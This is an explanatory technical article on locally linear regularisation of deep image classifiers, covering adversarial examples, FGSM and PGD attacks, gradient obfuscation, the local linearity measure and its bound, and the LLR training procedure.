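# Locally linear regularisation of deep classifiers: how it works and what it does to overfitting, generalisation and robustness

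## Classifiers, small perturbations and the meaning of smoothness

Locally linear regularisation is a way of training neural networks that sort inputs, usually images, into classes. It adds a penalty to the training objective, and the penalty grows as the network's loss near a training example departs from a straight-line approximation. The best-known version is the local linearity regulariser (LLR), which Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* as a faster way to make image classifiers withstand small, deliberately chosen changes to their inputs. A separate technique, mixup, encourages straight-line behaviour between training examples instead of around each one.

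### From an image to a loss

A classifier takes an input x, which for an image is a long list of pixel values, and computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose a network's logits for a picture are 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and −1 for "lorry". The probabilities are then about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%, so the network classifies the picture as "cat".

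Cross-entropy loss, written ℓ(x), is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. It is almost zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. The loss here is 0.35 if the picture shows a cat and 3.35 if it shows a lorry.

Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce the average loss over the training examples. Backpropagation computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, and an optimiser uses these derivatives to change the weights in small steps to lower the loss. Backpropagation can also compute the derivative of the loss with respect to the *input*. This input gradient, ∇ℓ(x), contains one number per pixel value, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased and the weights were held fixed.

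Most experiments in this field use either CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel colour images in ten classes, or ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so its input gradient has 3,072 entries.

### Adversarial examples

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an input that is close to a natural input and that the classifier gets wrong. The distance is usually limited by the perturbation radius ε, the most that any single input coordinate may change. At ε = 8/255, the standard radius for CIFAR-10, a red value of 120 (on the scale from 0 to 255) may become anything from 112 to 128, and the attacker chooses the change separately for each of the image's 3,072 values. Far smaller changes can be enough. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial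 Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), a perturbation the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image changed an ImageNet network's answer.

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the effect of such tiny changes to the number of inputs. For example, a score might be a weighted sum of 3,072 inputs, each scaled from 0 to 1, with every weight of size 0.01. Shifting every input by 8/255 in whichever direction raises the score increases the total by 8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. If each input instead moves up or down at random by the same amount, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.017. A classifier can therefore be robust to visible noise and still fail on an invisible perturbation.

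Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly without an attack, and adversarial accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack. For ordinary networks, the two are almost unrelated. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) reports a CIFAR-10 network with 94.9% clean accuracy and 0.0% adversarial accuracy at a perturbation radius of 8/255. Defences have since improved greatly. The most robust CIFAR-10 model surveyed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% adversarial accuracy at the same radius, but it still misclassifies about a quarter of the test images under attack.

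### Adversarial training

Most of that progress rests on adversarial training: perturb each training input so as to raise the loss as much as possible within the radius, then train on the perturbed input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that everyone now uses, a minimum over a maximum:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ, with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε, of ℓ(x + δ; y, θ) ]

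Here y is the correct label and δ the perturbation. In the inner maximisation, the attacker changes the image while the weights stay fixed, and in the outer minimisation, the trainer changes the weights while the perturbed image stays fixed. The inner problem is NP-hard, and nobody can solve it exactly for a large network. In practice, the maximum is replaced by the highest loss that a fast search can find, and much of this subject follows from that approximation.

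The cheapest search is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues. It computes the input gradient once and moves every coordinate by the full radius in the direction of its gradient's sign:

δ = ε · sign(∇ℓ(x))

With two inputs, an input gradient of (0.5, −2) and ε = 0.1, the perturbation is (0.1, −0.1), and the gradient predicts a rise in loss of 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25. No other perturbation within the radius has a higher predicted rise, but the actual rise may differ. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that FGSM is guaranteed to find the worst perturbation if the input gradient is constant throughout the radius, that is, if the loss is linear there.

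Projected gradient descent (PGD) relies less on that assumption, because it takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. (The name is a little confusing, since the attack climbs the loss.) The loop runs as follows:

1. Start from δ = 0 or from a random δ within the radius.
2. Compute the input gradient at x + δ, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.
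3. Move each coordinate of δ by a step size α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Clip any coordinate that has left the range from −ε to ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until N steps are complete.

Adversarial training then makes one more forward and backward pass at x + δ to update the weights. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 within a radius of 8, on the 0–255 scale. To test the search, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that PGD gets near the true maximum, though it can't rule out an isolated peak that gradients never lead to.

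Ordinary training needs one forward-and-backward pass per batch of images, training with FGSM needs two, and training with N-step PGD needs N + 1. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, timed one sweep through the CIFAR-10 training images on a single graphics card at 25 seconds with FGSM and 105 seconds with seven-step PGD. The measured ratio of 4.2 is close to the ratio of 4 expected from eight passes against two. The time saved is an obvious reason to train with as few steps as possible.

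### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

FGSM and PGD both need input gradients that point somewhere useful. Gradient obfuscation is the situation in which they don't: the loss surface around the input is so irregular, or so flat, that gradient attacks fail although adversarial examples exist within the radius. (Athalye and colleagues call the general phenomenon "gradient masking" and keep "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design guarantees it. Qin and colleagues use "obfuscation" more loosely, for surfaces that arise in training as well.)

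On an irregular loss surface, the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss a short distance away, so a search with few steps can miss adversarial examples. A flat surface gives the search no direction to follow. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers for voting data that often gave one class a probability of exactly 1. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label, so when rounding makes the two equal, the input gradient is exactly zero. The attack then stays where it started, and the evaluation records the image as robust.

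More generally, any attack yields only a lower bound on the worst loss within the radius, and so adversarial accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound on the real thing. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) calls the difference between the true adversarial risk and the measured one the model's "obscurity" to that attack. It can be large even when no one has set out to hide anything, as these CIFAR-10 accuracies show:

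| Network | Radius | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues) | 4/255 | 38.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| The same network after further training on adversarial examples | 4/255 | 61.0% | 57.2% | 56.9% |
| Adversarial training with PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | 8/255 | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

Testing the ordinary network with FGSM alone would suggest that it withstands more than a third of attacks, when it withstands practically none. Training on adversarial examples shrinks the discrepancy to about four points at the smaller radius. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports a worse case. As a network's robustness collapsed, its accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86%, while a ten-step attack was breaking the model.

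Published defences have had the same problem. Athalye and colleagues examined nine from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Their paper lists warning signs of obfuscated gradients: a one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one, random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient search found none, or an attack with no limit on its radius still fails on some images. Adversarial training with PGD was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients.

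### Three kinds of overfitting

Pan's collapse has a name, and it is easy to mix up with two other things that also go by "overfitting".

In ordinary overfitting, a network keeps improving on its training examples but gets worse on unseen, unperturbed examples. In robust overfitting, adversarial accuracy on test images gradually falls during long adversarial training, while adversarial accuracy on the training images keeps rising. In catastrophic overfitting, a term from Wong and colleagues, accuracy under multi-step attack suddenly falls to near zero while the network still resists the single-step attack it trains on.

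Robust overfitting is much slower than catastrophic overfitting. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, saw adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 fall from 56.8% at its best to 48.6% at the end of a 200-epoch run (an epoch is one sweep through the training set). Pan saw adversarial accuracy fall from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. Rice and colleagues also give a practical way to tell the two apart, which is to run a stronger attack on the *training* images. This exposes catastrophic overfitting at once. It doesn't reveal robust overfitting, because the network does well on the images it has trained on.

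### What "smooth" can mean

People often say a robust network has a "smooth" loss around each input. The word covers three properties, and a network can have one without the others. The rows below show this for a loss with a single input. In each row, the radius is 0.1, the loss at x is 1, and the worst perturbation raises it by 0.5, so an attacker who knew the whole curve would do equal damage in every case. The linearity gap, in the fourth column, is the difference between the actual loss and the straight-line prediction from x.

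| Loss at x + δ | Slope at x | Second derivative at x | Linearity gap at δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp: 1 + 5δ | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Bowl: 1 + 50δ² | 0 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Kink: 1 + 10 · max(0, δ − 0.05) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

FGSM finds the exact maximum loss on the ramp. On the bowl and the kink, the gradient at x is zero, so FGSM doesn't move and finds no increase in loss. PGD with a random start climbs the bowl from almost anywhere, but it climbs the kink only if it starts in the quarter of the allowed interval above 0.05.

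*Small slope* means a small input gradient. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes training that penalises the squared input gradient, an idea Drucker and Le Cun introduced in 1992 as "double backpropagation". The bowl and the kink show why a small slope alone is not enough. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the same warning for real networks: small gradients can hamper gradient-based attacks while leaving the network just as vulnerable to small perturbations.

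*Small curvature* means that the input gradient changes slowly as the input moves. The second derivatives of the loss form a matrix, the Hessian, with 3,072 rows and columns for a CIFAR-10 image, and its eigenvalues give the curvature in different directions. The bowl has high curvature at x, while the kink has none. Similar kinks occur in real networks, many of which use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and makes the logits piecewise linear in the input. The second derivatives of the logits are then zero almost everywhere, however sharply the slope changes where the pieces meet. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore compared input gradients at two points a finite distance apart, which detects bends that second derivatives at a single point miss.

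*A small linearity gap* is a statement about the loss itself at a definite distance from x:

g(δ; x) = | ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x) |

The term δᵀ∇ℓ(x) is the change in loss that the gradient predicts, computed by multiplying each coordinate of the perturbation by the matching entry of the input gradient and adding up the results. The gap is zero everywhere on the ramp. It detects both the bowl and the kink because it depends on the loss around x as well as at x.

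A small gap does not make a network robust, as the ramp shows. This bears on an old dispute in which Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues answered that linearity near the data helps. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that ordinary inputs and their FGSM counterparts lie on different linear pieces of the network, with more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along random ones. That counts against a literal reading of the linear explanation, although the number of pieces is a poor measure of how sharply the function bends where they meet.

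The two positions can be reconciled. If the loss is exactly linear within the radius ε, it can rise by at most ε times the sum of the absolute entries of the input gradient, and a single FGSM step achieves that rise. Linearity therefore makes the worst case easy to find, but the worst case is harmless only if the slope is also small. Goodfellow and colleagues were describing linear behaviour with a steep slope, whereas LLR penalises both the linearity gap and the change in loss that the gradient predicts.

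## Measuring local linearity, and why it limits adversarial loss

The linearity gap g(δ; x) compares the loss with its straight-line prediction at a single perturbed input. An attacker may pick any perturbation within the radius, so a measure of linearity around x has to cover them all. Qin and colleagues take the largest gap and call it the local linearity measure:

γ(ε, x) = max over δ, with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε, of | ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x) |

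For the one-input losses compared earlier, γ(0.1, x) is 0 for the ramp and 0.5 for both the bowl and the kink. γ has the same units as the loss, which for cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. A gap of 0.69 therefore means that this probability is half or double what the gradient predicts, and a gap of 10 means that it is off by a factor of about 22,000.

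Finding γ means maximising the gap over δ, much as an attacker maximises the loss. Qin and colleagues estimate it with 50 steps of PGD, using the Adam optimiser to set the step size for each coordinate. To increase the gap, each step uses the difference between the input gradients at x + δ and x. That difference is zero at δ = 0, so the search has to start from a nonzero δ.

### Linearity and the strength of the training attack

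Qin and colleagues developed the regulariser after measuring γ during adversarial training. They trained a Wide-ResNet-28-10 (a residual network 28 layers deep and ten times the usual width) on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, in separate runs with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 PGD steps per training perturbation, and tracked γ on the training images. They then attacked the test images with a strong search that targets each wrong class in turn.

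| PGD steps in training | γ, order of magnitude | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

Increasing the number of steps from two to four reduces γ about a hundredfold and raises adversarial accuracy from zero to 46%. Increasing it from four to sixteen adds less than a quarter of a percentage point. Clean accuracy is a poor indicator of these differences, since the two networks with no robustness score only about three points below the others.

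In the table, γ and robustness change together, but the number of steps drives both, so the table can't show that one causes the other. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (Li and Yu, 2022) tracks the linearity gap at the FGSM perturbation, averaged over the training set, during single-step training. The gap rose sharply just as adversarial accuracy collapsed. It stayed negligible throughout training with TRADES, which builds its perturbations in several steps. This is stronger evidence of a causal link than a comparison of finished networks, but it doesn't establish which change comes first.

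A small γ also doesn't necessarily mean that the loss is close to linear, because γ is an absolute error. If every change in the loss became ten times smaller, γ would too, even though the surface kept the same shape. Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, measured a relative error instead. For image encoders, the part of a network that turns an image into a list of features, they recorded how far an image can move in random directions before the features differ from their linear prediction by more than 10%. For ordinarily trained encoders, the median distance was less than a third of one step on the 0–255 scale.

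Adversarial training had mixed effects on that distance. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the distance rose from 0.23 steps to between 0.38 and 0.46 with training radii of 1/255 to 4/255, but fell to 0.09 at 8/255. When the training perturbations were limited in Euclidean length instead, the distance hardly changed, but the mean square of the predicted change in the features fell by a factor of about 1,700.

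These results are about features and random directions, so they don't contradict the CIFAR-10 measurement of the loss. But they suggest that an adversarially trained network may have a small γ partly because its loss changes so little, not because a straight line fits the changes especially well. The absolute error is what matters for robustness, as the next result shows.

### The bound

Proposition 4.1 of Qin and colleagues applies to every perturbation δ within the radius:

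| ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) | ≤ | δᵀ∇ℓ(x) | + γ(ε, x)

In words, the loss can't change by more than the change that the gradient predicts plus the local linearity measure. The proof takes three steps:

1. Add and subtract the predicted change: ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) = δᵀ∇ℓ(x) + [ ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x) ].
2. The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, and the absolute value of the bracket is g(δ; x). So the change in loss is at most | δᵀ∇ℓ(x) | + g(δ; x).
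3. γ(ε, x) is the largest value of g within the radius, so g(δ; x) ≤ γ(ε, x).

A conference reviewer of the paper by Qin and colleagues called this analysis trivial, which is fair because the proof would work with any other vector in place of the gradient. The gradient is the natural choice because it is the only vector for which the gap shrinks faster than the perturbation. The proposition is useful in practice because it splits the possible increase in loss into a slope part and a bending part, and a training procedure can estimate and penalise both.

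The same reasoning gives a guarantee for single-step attacks such as FGSM. Write S for the sum of the absolute entries of the input gradient. Under the linear approximation, the loss can rise by at most εS, and FGSM picks the perturbation that achieves this. By the proposition, no perturbation raises the true loss by more than εS + γ, and the same argument shows that FGSM raises it by at least εS − γ. FGSM therefore falls short of the true maximum by at most 2γ. The shortfall is at most 0.2 when γ is 0.1, but it could be as large as 20 when γ is 10, which makes the guarantee useless. This fits the table above, where training on weak attacks failed on exactly the networks with a large γ.

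If the network gives the correct class a probability above one half, it must predict that class. A probability of one half corresponds to a loss of log 2, or about 0.693. So if ℓ(x) + εS + γ is below 0.693, no perturbation within the radius can change the network's correct answer.

### A linear classifier with a curved loss

A linear classifier for two classes computes a score wᵀx + b and answers according to its sign. The margin m is the score, with its sign flipped if the correct class is the negative one, so a positive margin means a correct answer. The cross-entropy loss is then log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), the logistic loss. A perturbation within the radius ε can change the margin by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

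Suppose the margin is 2 and a perturbation can change it by 1. (The score with 3,072 weights of 0.01, described earlier, can change by 0.96 at a radius of 8/255.) The numbers are as follows:

- The loss before the attack is log(1 + e⁻²) = 0.127.
- The loss rises at a rate of 1/(1 + e²) = 0.119 per unit of lost margin, so the predicted rise is 0.119.
- The attack lowers the margin to 1, where the loss is log(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.313. The actual rise is 0.186.
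- The gap is 0.186 − 0.119 = 0.067. Moving the margin up to 3 instead gives a gap of only 0.041, so γ = 0.067.

The bound is exact here, since 0.119 + 0.067 = 0.186. Although this classifier's logits are linear in the input, the gradient accounts for less than two thirds of the rise in loss. All of the curvature in the loss comes from the softmax and the logarithm.

ReLU networks behave in the same way on a small enough scale. Their logits are piecewise linear, but the cross-entropy loss is still curved within each piece. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) gives a closed formula for the second derivatives of the loss. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018) proves that the loss never curves downward, except at the kinks where linear pieces meet. It also shows that the matrix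 of second derivatives has rank at most the number of classes, so the loss for a CIFAR-10 image can curve in at most ten independent directions out of 3,072 until the perturbation reaches a kink.

Changing the margin or the weights in the example brings out how differently slope and bending can behave:

| Margin | Largest change in margin | Loss before | Predicted rise | γ | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
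| 2 | 1 | 0.127 | 0.119 | 0.067 | 0.186 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.127 | 0.477 | 1.523 | 2.000 |
| −4 | 1 | 4.018 | 0.982 | 0.012 | 0.989 |

In the second row, the weights are four times as large. The attack now turns a correct answer into a wrong one, and the gradient predicts less than a quarter of the increase in loss. In the third row, the classifier is confidently wrong before the attack. Its loss is almost perfectly linear, with the smallest γ in the table, but it is also very steep, so a small γ is not a good sign on an example that the network gets badly wrong.

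### Does a small γ force a small slope?

The third row looks like bad news for anyone hoping to train with γ alone. Qin and colleagues nevertheless argue that, for standard losses and under certain approximations, a small γ also limits the slope part of the bound. Their argument rests on the Gauss–Newton approximation, which treats the logits as linear in the input and keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the logits:

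ℓ(x + δ) = ℓ(x) + δᵀ∇ℓ(x) + ½ δᵀGδ + ρ(δ), with G = JᵀHJ

Here J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the input, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits, and ρ(δ) is whatever error remains. The loss must be convex in the logits, as cross-entropy and squared error both are, so that the curvature term can't be negative. Moving the first two terms on the right to the other side gives

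½ δᵀGδ ≤ g(δ; x) + |ρ(δ)| ≤ γ + |ρ(δ)|

A small γ therefore means small Gauss–Newton curvature, provided that ρ is small. The remaining task is to get from curvature to slope.

Squared error is the easier case. The loss is half the squared length of the residual r, the difference between the target and the output. H is then the identity matrix, so the squared length of Jδ is at most 2(γ + |ρ|). The predicted change in loss is, apart from its sign, the product of Jδ and r. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its square is at most the squared length of Jδ times the squared length of r, and the latter is 2ℓ(x). Hence

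| δᵀ∇ℓ(x) | ≤ 2 √( ℓ(x) · (γ + |ρ(δ)|) )

The published Proposition C.1 has an extra factor of 2 under the root. It is still true, just looser than it needs to be.

For cross-entropy, Proposition C.2 states that

| δᵀ∇ℓ(x) | ≤ √( (2/p) · (γ + |ρ(δ)|) )

where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. Qin and colleagues prove it by factorising H, but there is a shorter route. Let Δz = Jδ be the list of predicted changes in the logits, and average those changes using the class probabilities as weights. The predicted change in loss is this average minus the change in the correct class's logit. The curvature δᵀGδ is the variance of the changes around the same average. The correct class alone contributes p times its squared distance from the average to that variance, so the squared slope term is at most δᵀGδ / p. Substituting the limit on the curvature gives the result.

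In the first logistic example, p is 0.881, γ is 0.067 and ρ is 0.015, so the limit on the predicted rise is 0.43. The actual predicted rise is 0.119, so the bound holds but is loose by a factor of more than three. For the confidently wrong example, p is 0.018 and the limit is about 1.28, which allows the steep slope of 0.982. The ordinary loss has to stay in the training objective because it pushes p up, and a small γ constrains the slope tightly only when p is high.

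The square root weakens the result further. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and has a γ of 0.1, the slope part can be as large as 0.47, nearly five times γ, even when we ignore ρ. Adding the starting loss of 0.105 and γ gives 0.677, barely under 0.693, the loss at which a mistake becomes possible. The guarantee disappears if the network is less confident or ρ is not negligible.

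Ignoring ρ may not be safe, because the ramp from the earlier comparison has a γ of zero but a slope of 5. A network trained with cross-entropy could produce such a loss only if its logits bent in just the right way to cancel the curvature of the softmax, which would make ρ as large as the curvature term, with the opposite sign. The argument in effect assumes that this doesn't happen.

*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) provides a little evidence on this point. It reports the remainder of an approximation based on the Fisher information matrix, which equals G for cross-entropy. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, with four adversarially trained networks and a radius of 8/255, the remainder was between 0.000027 and 0.0017, always less than 0.1% of the matrix's norm. This is encouraging, but the remainder should be compared with the curvature along the perturbation, which can be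 far smaller than the norm. The networks were also already robust, whereas the approximation is most doubtful early in training or on an irregular loss surface.

The more direct test is to train without the slope term. On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues found that penalising γ alone gave 49.38% adversarial accuracy, against 51.13% with both terms. On ImageNet, at a radius of 4/255 and under a different attack, the figures were 41.3% and 47.0%. Penalising γ alone therefore achieves most of the adversarial accuracy, as the theory predicts, but adding the slope penalty still gives a useful improvement on ImageNet, the harder dataset.

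### The objection that networks are already too linear

This seems to conflict with the view of Goodfellow and colleagues that networks are already too linear. They pointed out that designers choose components such as ReLUs because near-linear networks are easier to train.

The clearest case in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" is a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s. It made errors on 1.6% of ordinary images and on 99% of images that FGSM had perturbed by a quarter of the pixel range. FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation for such a model, because the score is linear and the loss rises whenever the margin falls. The paper also tested other models on adversarial images made for a deep network. When a shallow linear classifier also got these images wrong, it chose the same wrong class as the deep network 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for a deliberately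 non-linear model. This suggested that deep networks share a linear component, which would explain why an adversarial image made for one network often fools another.

Later work partly supports them. *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2020) finds that when ReLUs are removed from the later layers of larger networks, which makes the networks more linear, adversarial examples made on them fool other networks more often. This result concerns why attacks transfer, so it is only indirect evidence about why networks are vulnerable.

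There is little good evidence that ordinary networks are linear over the range of an attack. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* compares the input gradient at an image with the gradients along the straight path to its FGSM counterpart, and reports an average error of more than 250%. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, since gradients can differ in many coordinates without much effect on the loss along the path. Szymkowiak and colleagues ran a less demanding test on four ImageNet classifiers, taking a gradient-sign step of about a third of a grey level and measuring the change in a heavily smoothed version of the network's top log-probability. The gradient correctly predicted the sign of the change in at least 97.8% of images but usually overestimated its size, with the median change only 31% to 64% of the prediction.

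Linearity is not harmful in itself. For a linear classifier, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example as a normalised margin. When the attacker's limit applies to each coordinate, this distance is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights. It is twice the attacker's radius in the first row of the logistic table and half the radius in the second. Both classifiers are linear, but the second has larger weights and only it is vulnerable. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who approach linearity through curvature, derive bounds on the smallest successful perturbation that decrease as either the gradient or the curvature grows.

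The objection still holds for models that are linear *everywhere*. Such a model has a single slope for the whole input space, so if it is steep enough to separate the classes, it is just as steep next to every training image. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves noted that a shallow linear model cannot be flat near its training points and still give different points different outputs. A deep network can do both by staying nearly flat within 8/255 of each image and changing its answer somewhere in between, which requires strong non-linearity on a larger scale. γ does not restrict this larger-scale non-linearity because it only measures linearity within ε of each image.

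### Linear regions are something else

"Locally linear" has another established meaning for ReLU networks. Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off, outputting zero. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, call the full list of on and off states an activation pattern. The inputs that share a pattern form a linear region, which is a convex shape with flat sides. Within that region, the logits are exactly a linear function of the input plus a constant.

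The distance from an input to the edge of its region is easy to calculate. Inside the region, the signal z entering each ReLU is linear in the input, so the ReLU switches at a distance of |z| divided by the length of z's input gradient. For example, a ReLU with a signal of 0.3 and a gradient of length 2 switches at a distance of 0.15. The smallest such distance over all ReLUs is the radius within which the gradients of the logits provably stay constant. Lee and colleagues train networks to enlarge this radius, partly because explanations based on gradients are unreliable when the gradients are unstable.

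A large linear region does not imply a small γ. The logistic classifier has no ReLUs, so its only linear region is the entire input space, yet its γ reached 1.523 in the second row of the table. A small γ also does not require large regions, because a perturbation can cross many boundaries at which the slope barely changes. Lee and colleagues note that neighbouring regions sometimes have exactly the same slope. Neither property alone guarantees robustness. They write that "a stable gradient can be large or small", and a large gradient helps an attacker even if it is stable.

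*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* reports that the same change in input crosses up to five times fewer linear pieces in a robustly trained network than in an ordinary one. The paper leaves open whether having fewer pieces makes a network robust or is only a side effect of robust training.

### Why an estimated γ certifies nothing

Lee and colleagues can prove that a gradient is constant within their radius, but a γ found by PGD doesn't provide a proven bound. The bound in Proposition 4.1 is guaranteed only if γ is at least the true maximum of the gap. PGD finds only a lower bound on that maximum, just as an attack finds only a lower bound on the worst loss. Using this γ in Proposition 4.1 therefore gives an estimate of the worst loss, which an attacker may be able to exceed.

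With the kink from the earlier comparison, the search for γ gets stuck from the same starting points as PGD. A search with a random start will therefore return a γ of zero three times out of four, when the true value is 0.5. Gradient obfuscation can thus make the search miss a large linearity gap, just as it makes an attack miss adversarial examples.

Real networks have narrow features of this sort. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* describes an aircraft collision-avoidance network whose advice varies with the distance to another plane. Sampling at regular distances showed only "weak left" advice over one stretch, but an exact calculation along the same line found a band of "strong left" in the middle. The exact method works because it examines a single line, whereas the box around a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions.

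Proving an upper limit on γ requires information about the whole box. *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026) bounds the error of the linear prediction by assuming a Lipschitz constant L for the input gradient, meaning that the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. The error is then at most ½L times the squared length of the perturbation. At a radius of 8/255, a CIFAR-10 perturbation can have a length of up to 1.74, so certifying that γ is at most 0.1 would require an L of about 0.066 or less throughout the box. In a ReLU network, the gradient generally jumps at the kinks, and no finite L exists for a box that contains such a jump.

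A large estimate is conclusive, because the search has found a perturbation where the linear prediction fails. The values near 10 after one-step and two-step training therefore show severe non-linearity. The values near 0.1 after training with longer attacks are less certain, because the 50-step search may have missed a perturbation with a larger gap between the loss and its linear prediction. Those networks' 46% accuracy under a separate, stronger attack makes a large undetected gap less likely on most images, but doesn't rule it out on any particular one.

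## The local linearity regulariser, step by step

Proposition 4.1 splits the possible rise in loss into a part that the input gradient predicts and a part that it misses. LLR turns each part into a penalty and adds both to the ordinary loss. Qin and colleagues minimise

average over (x, y) of [ ℓ(x) + λ γ(ε, x) + μ | δ\*ᵀ∇ℓ(x) | ]

Here δ\* is the perturbation within the radius that has the largest linearity gap, so g(δ\*; x) = γ(ε, x). The trainer chooses the positive weights λ and μ. The ordinary loss trains the network to classify correctly, the λ term penalises bending, and the μ term penalises slope in the direction of δ\*. In their experiments, Qin and colleagues also multiply the ordinary loss by 2 or 3, but the published equation omits this factor.

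The logistic classifiers from the previous section show how the terms compare. With the CIFAR-10 settings, which are 2 for the ordinary loss, λ = 4 and μ = 3, the contributions are:

| Margin | Largest change in margin | 2 × loss | 4 × γ | 3 × predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 6.09 | 1.43 |
| −4 | 1 | 8.04 | 0.05 | 2.95 |

Quadrupling the weights leaves the ordinary loss unchanged but makes the linearity penalty more than twenty times as large. For the confidently wrong classifier, the linearity penalty is negligible next to the ordinary loss, which is sensible because there is little point in making a wrong answer robust.

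### One training step

The procedure for one batch of images is as follows:

1. Compute the loss ℓ(x) and the input gradient ∇ℓ(x) for each clean image.
2. Draw a starting perturbation δ at random, with every coordinate uniform between −ε and ε.
3. Compute the gradient of the linearity gap with respect to δ, move δ so as to increase the gap, and clip any coordinate that has left the range from −ε to ε. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.
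4. At the final δ, compute the gap g(δ; x) and the predicted change | δᵀ∇ℓ(x) |, and add both to the ordinary loss with their weights.
5. Differentiate the total with respect to the network's weights θ and update them.

The search in step 3 needs the gradient of g. Write r(δ) for the gap before taking the absolute value:

r(δ) = ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x)

Only two of these terms depend on δ. The gradient of ℓ(x + δ) is the input gradient at the perturbed image, ∇ℓ(x + δ), and the gradient of δᵀ∇ℓ(x) is ∇ℓ(x). Taking the absolute value of r multiplies the result by the sign of r, so

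∇g(δ; x) = sign(r(δ)) · [ ∇ℓ(x + δ) − ∇ℓ(x) ]

The bracket is zero at δ = 0, so the search needs a random start. The clean image minimises g, the function the search has to maximise, because g is never negative and equals zero there. PGD on the ordinary loss does not have this problem, because its first step uses ∇ℓ(x), which is rarely zero.

The starting point also influences where the search ends. For the logistic classifier with a margin of 2, if the random start slightly lowers the margin, the search continues down to 1 and finds the true γ of 0.067. If the start slightly raises the margin, the search continues up to 3 and stops at a gap of 0.041. The two cases are equally likely, so about half of searches end at a perturbation that makes the image easier to classify. The harm is limited because the predicted change has the same absolute value of 0.119 on both sides, which leaves the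 slope penalty unaffected, and the linearity penalty is still well above zero.

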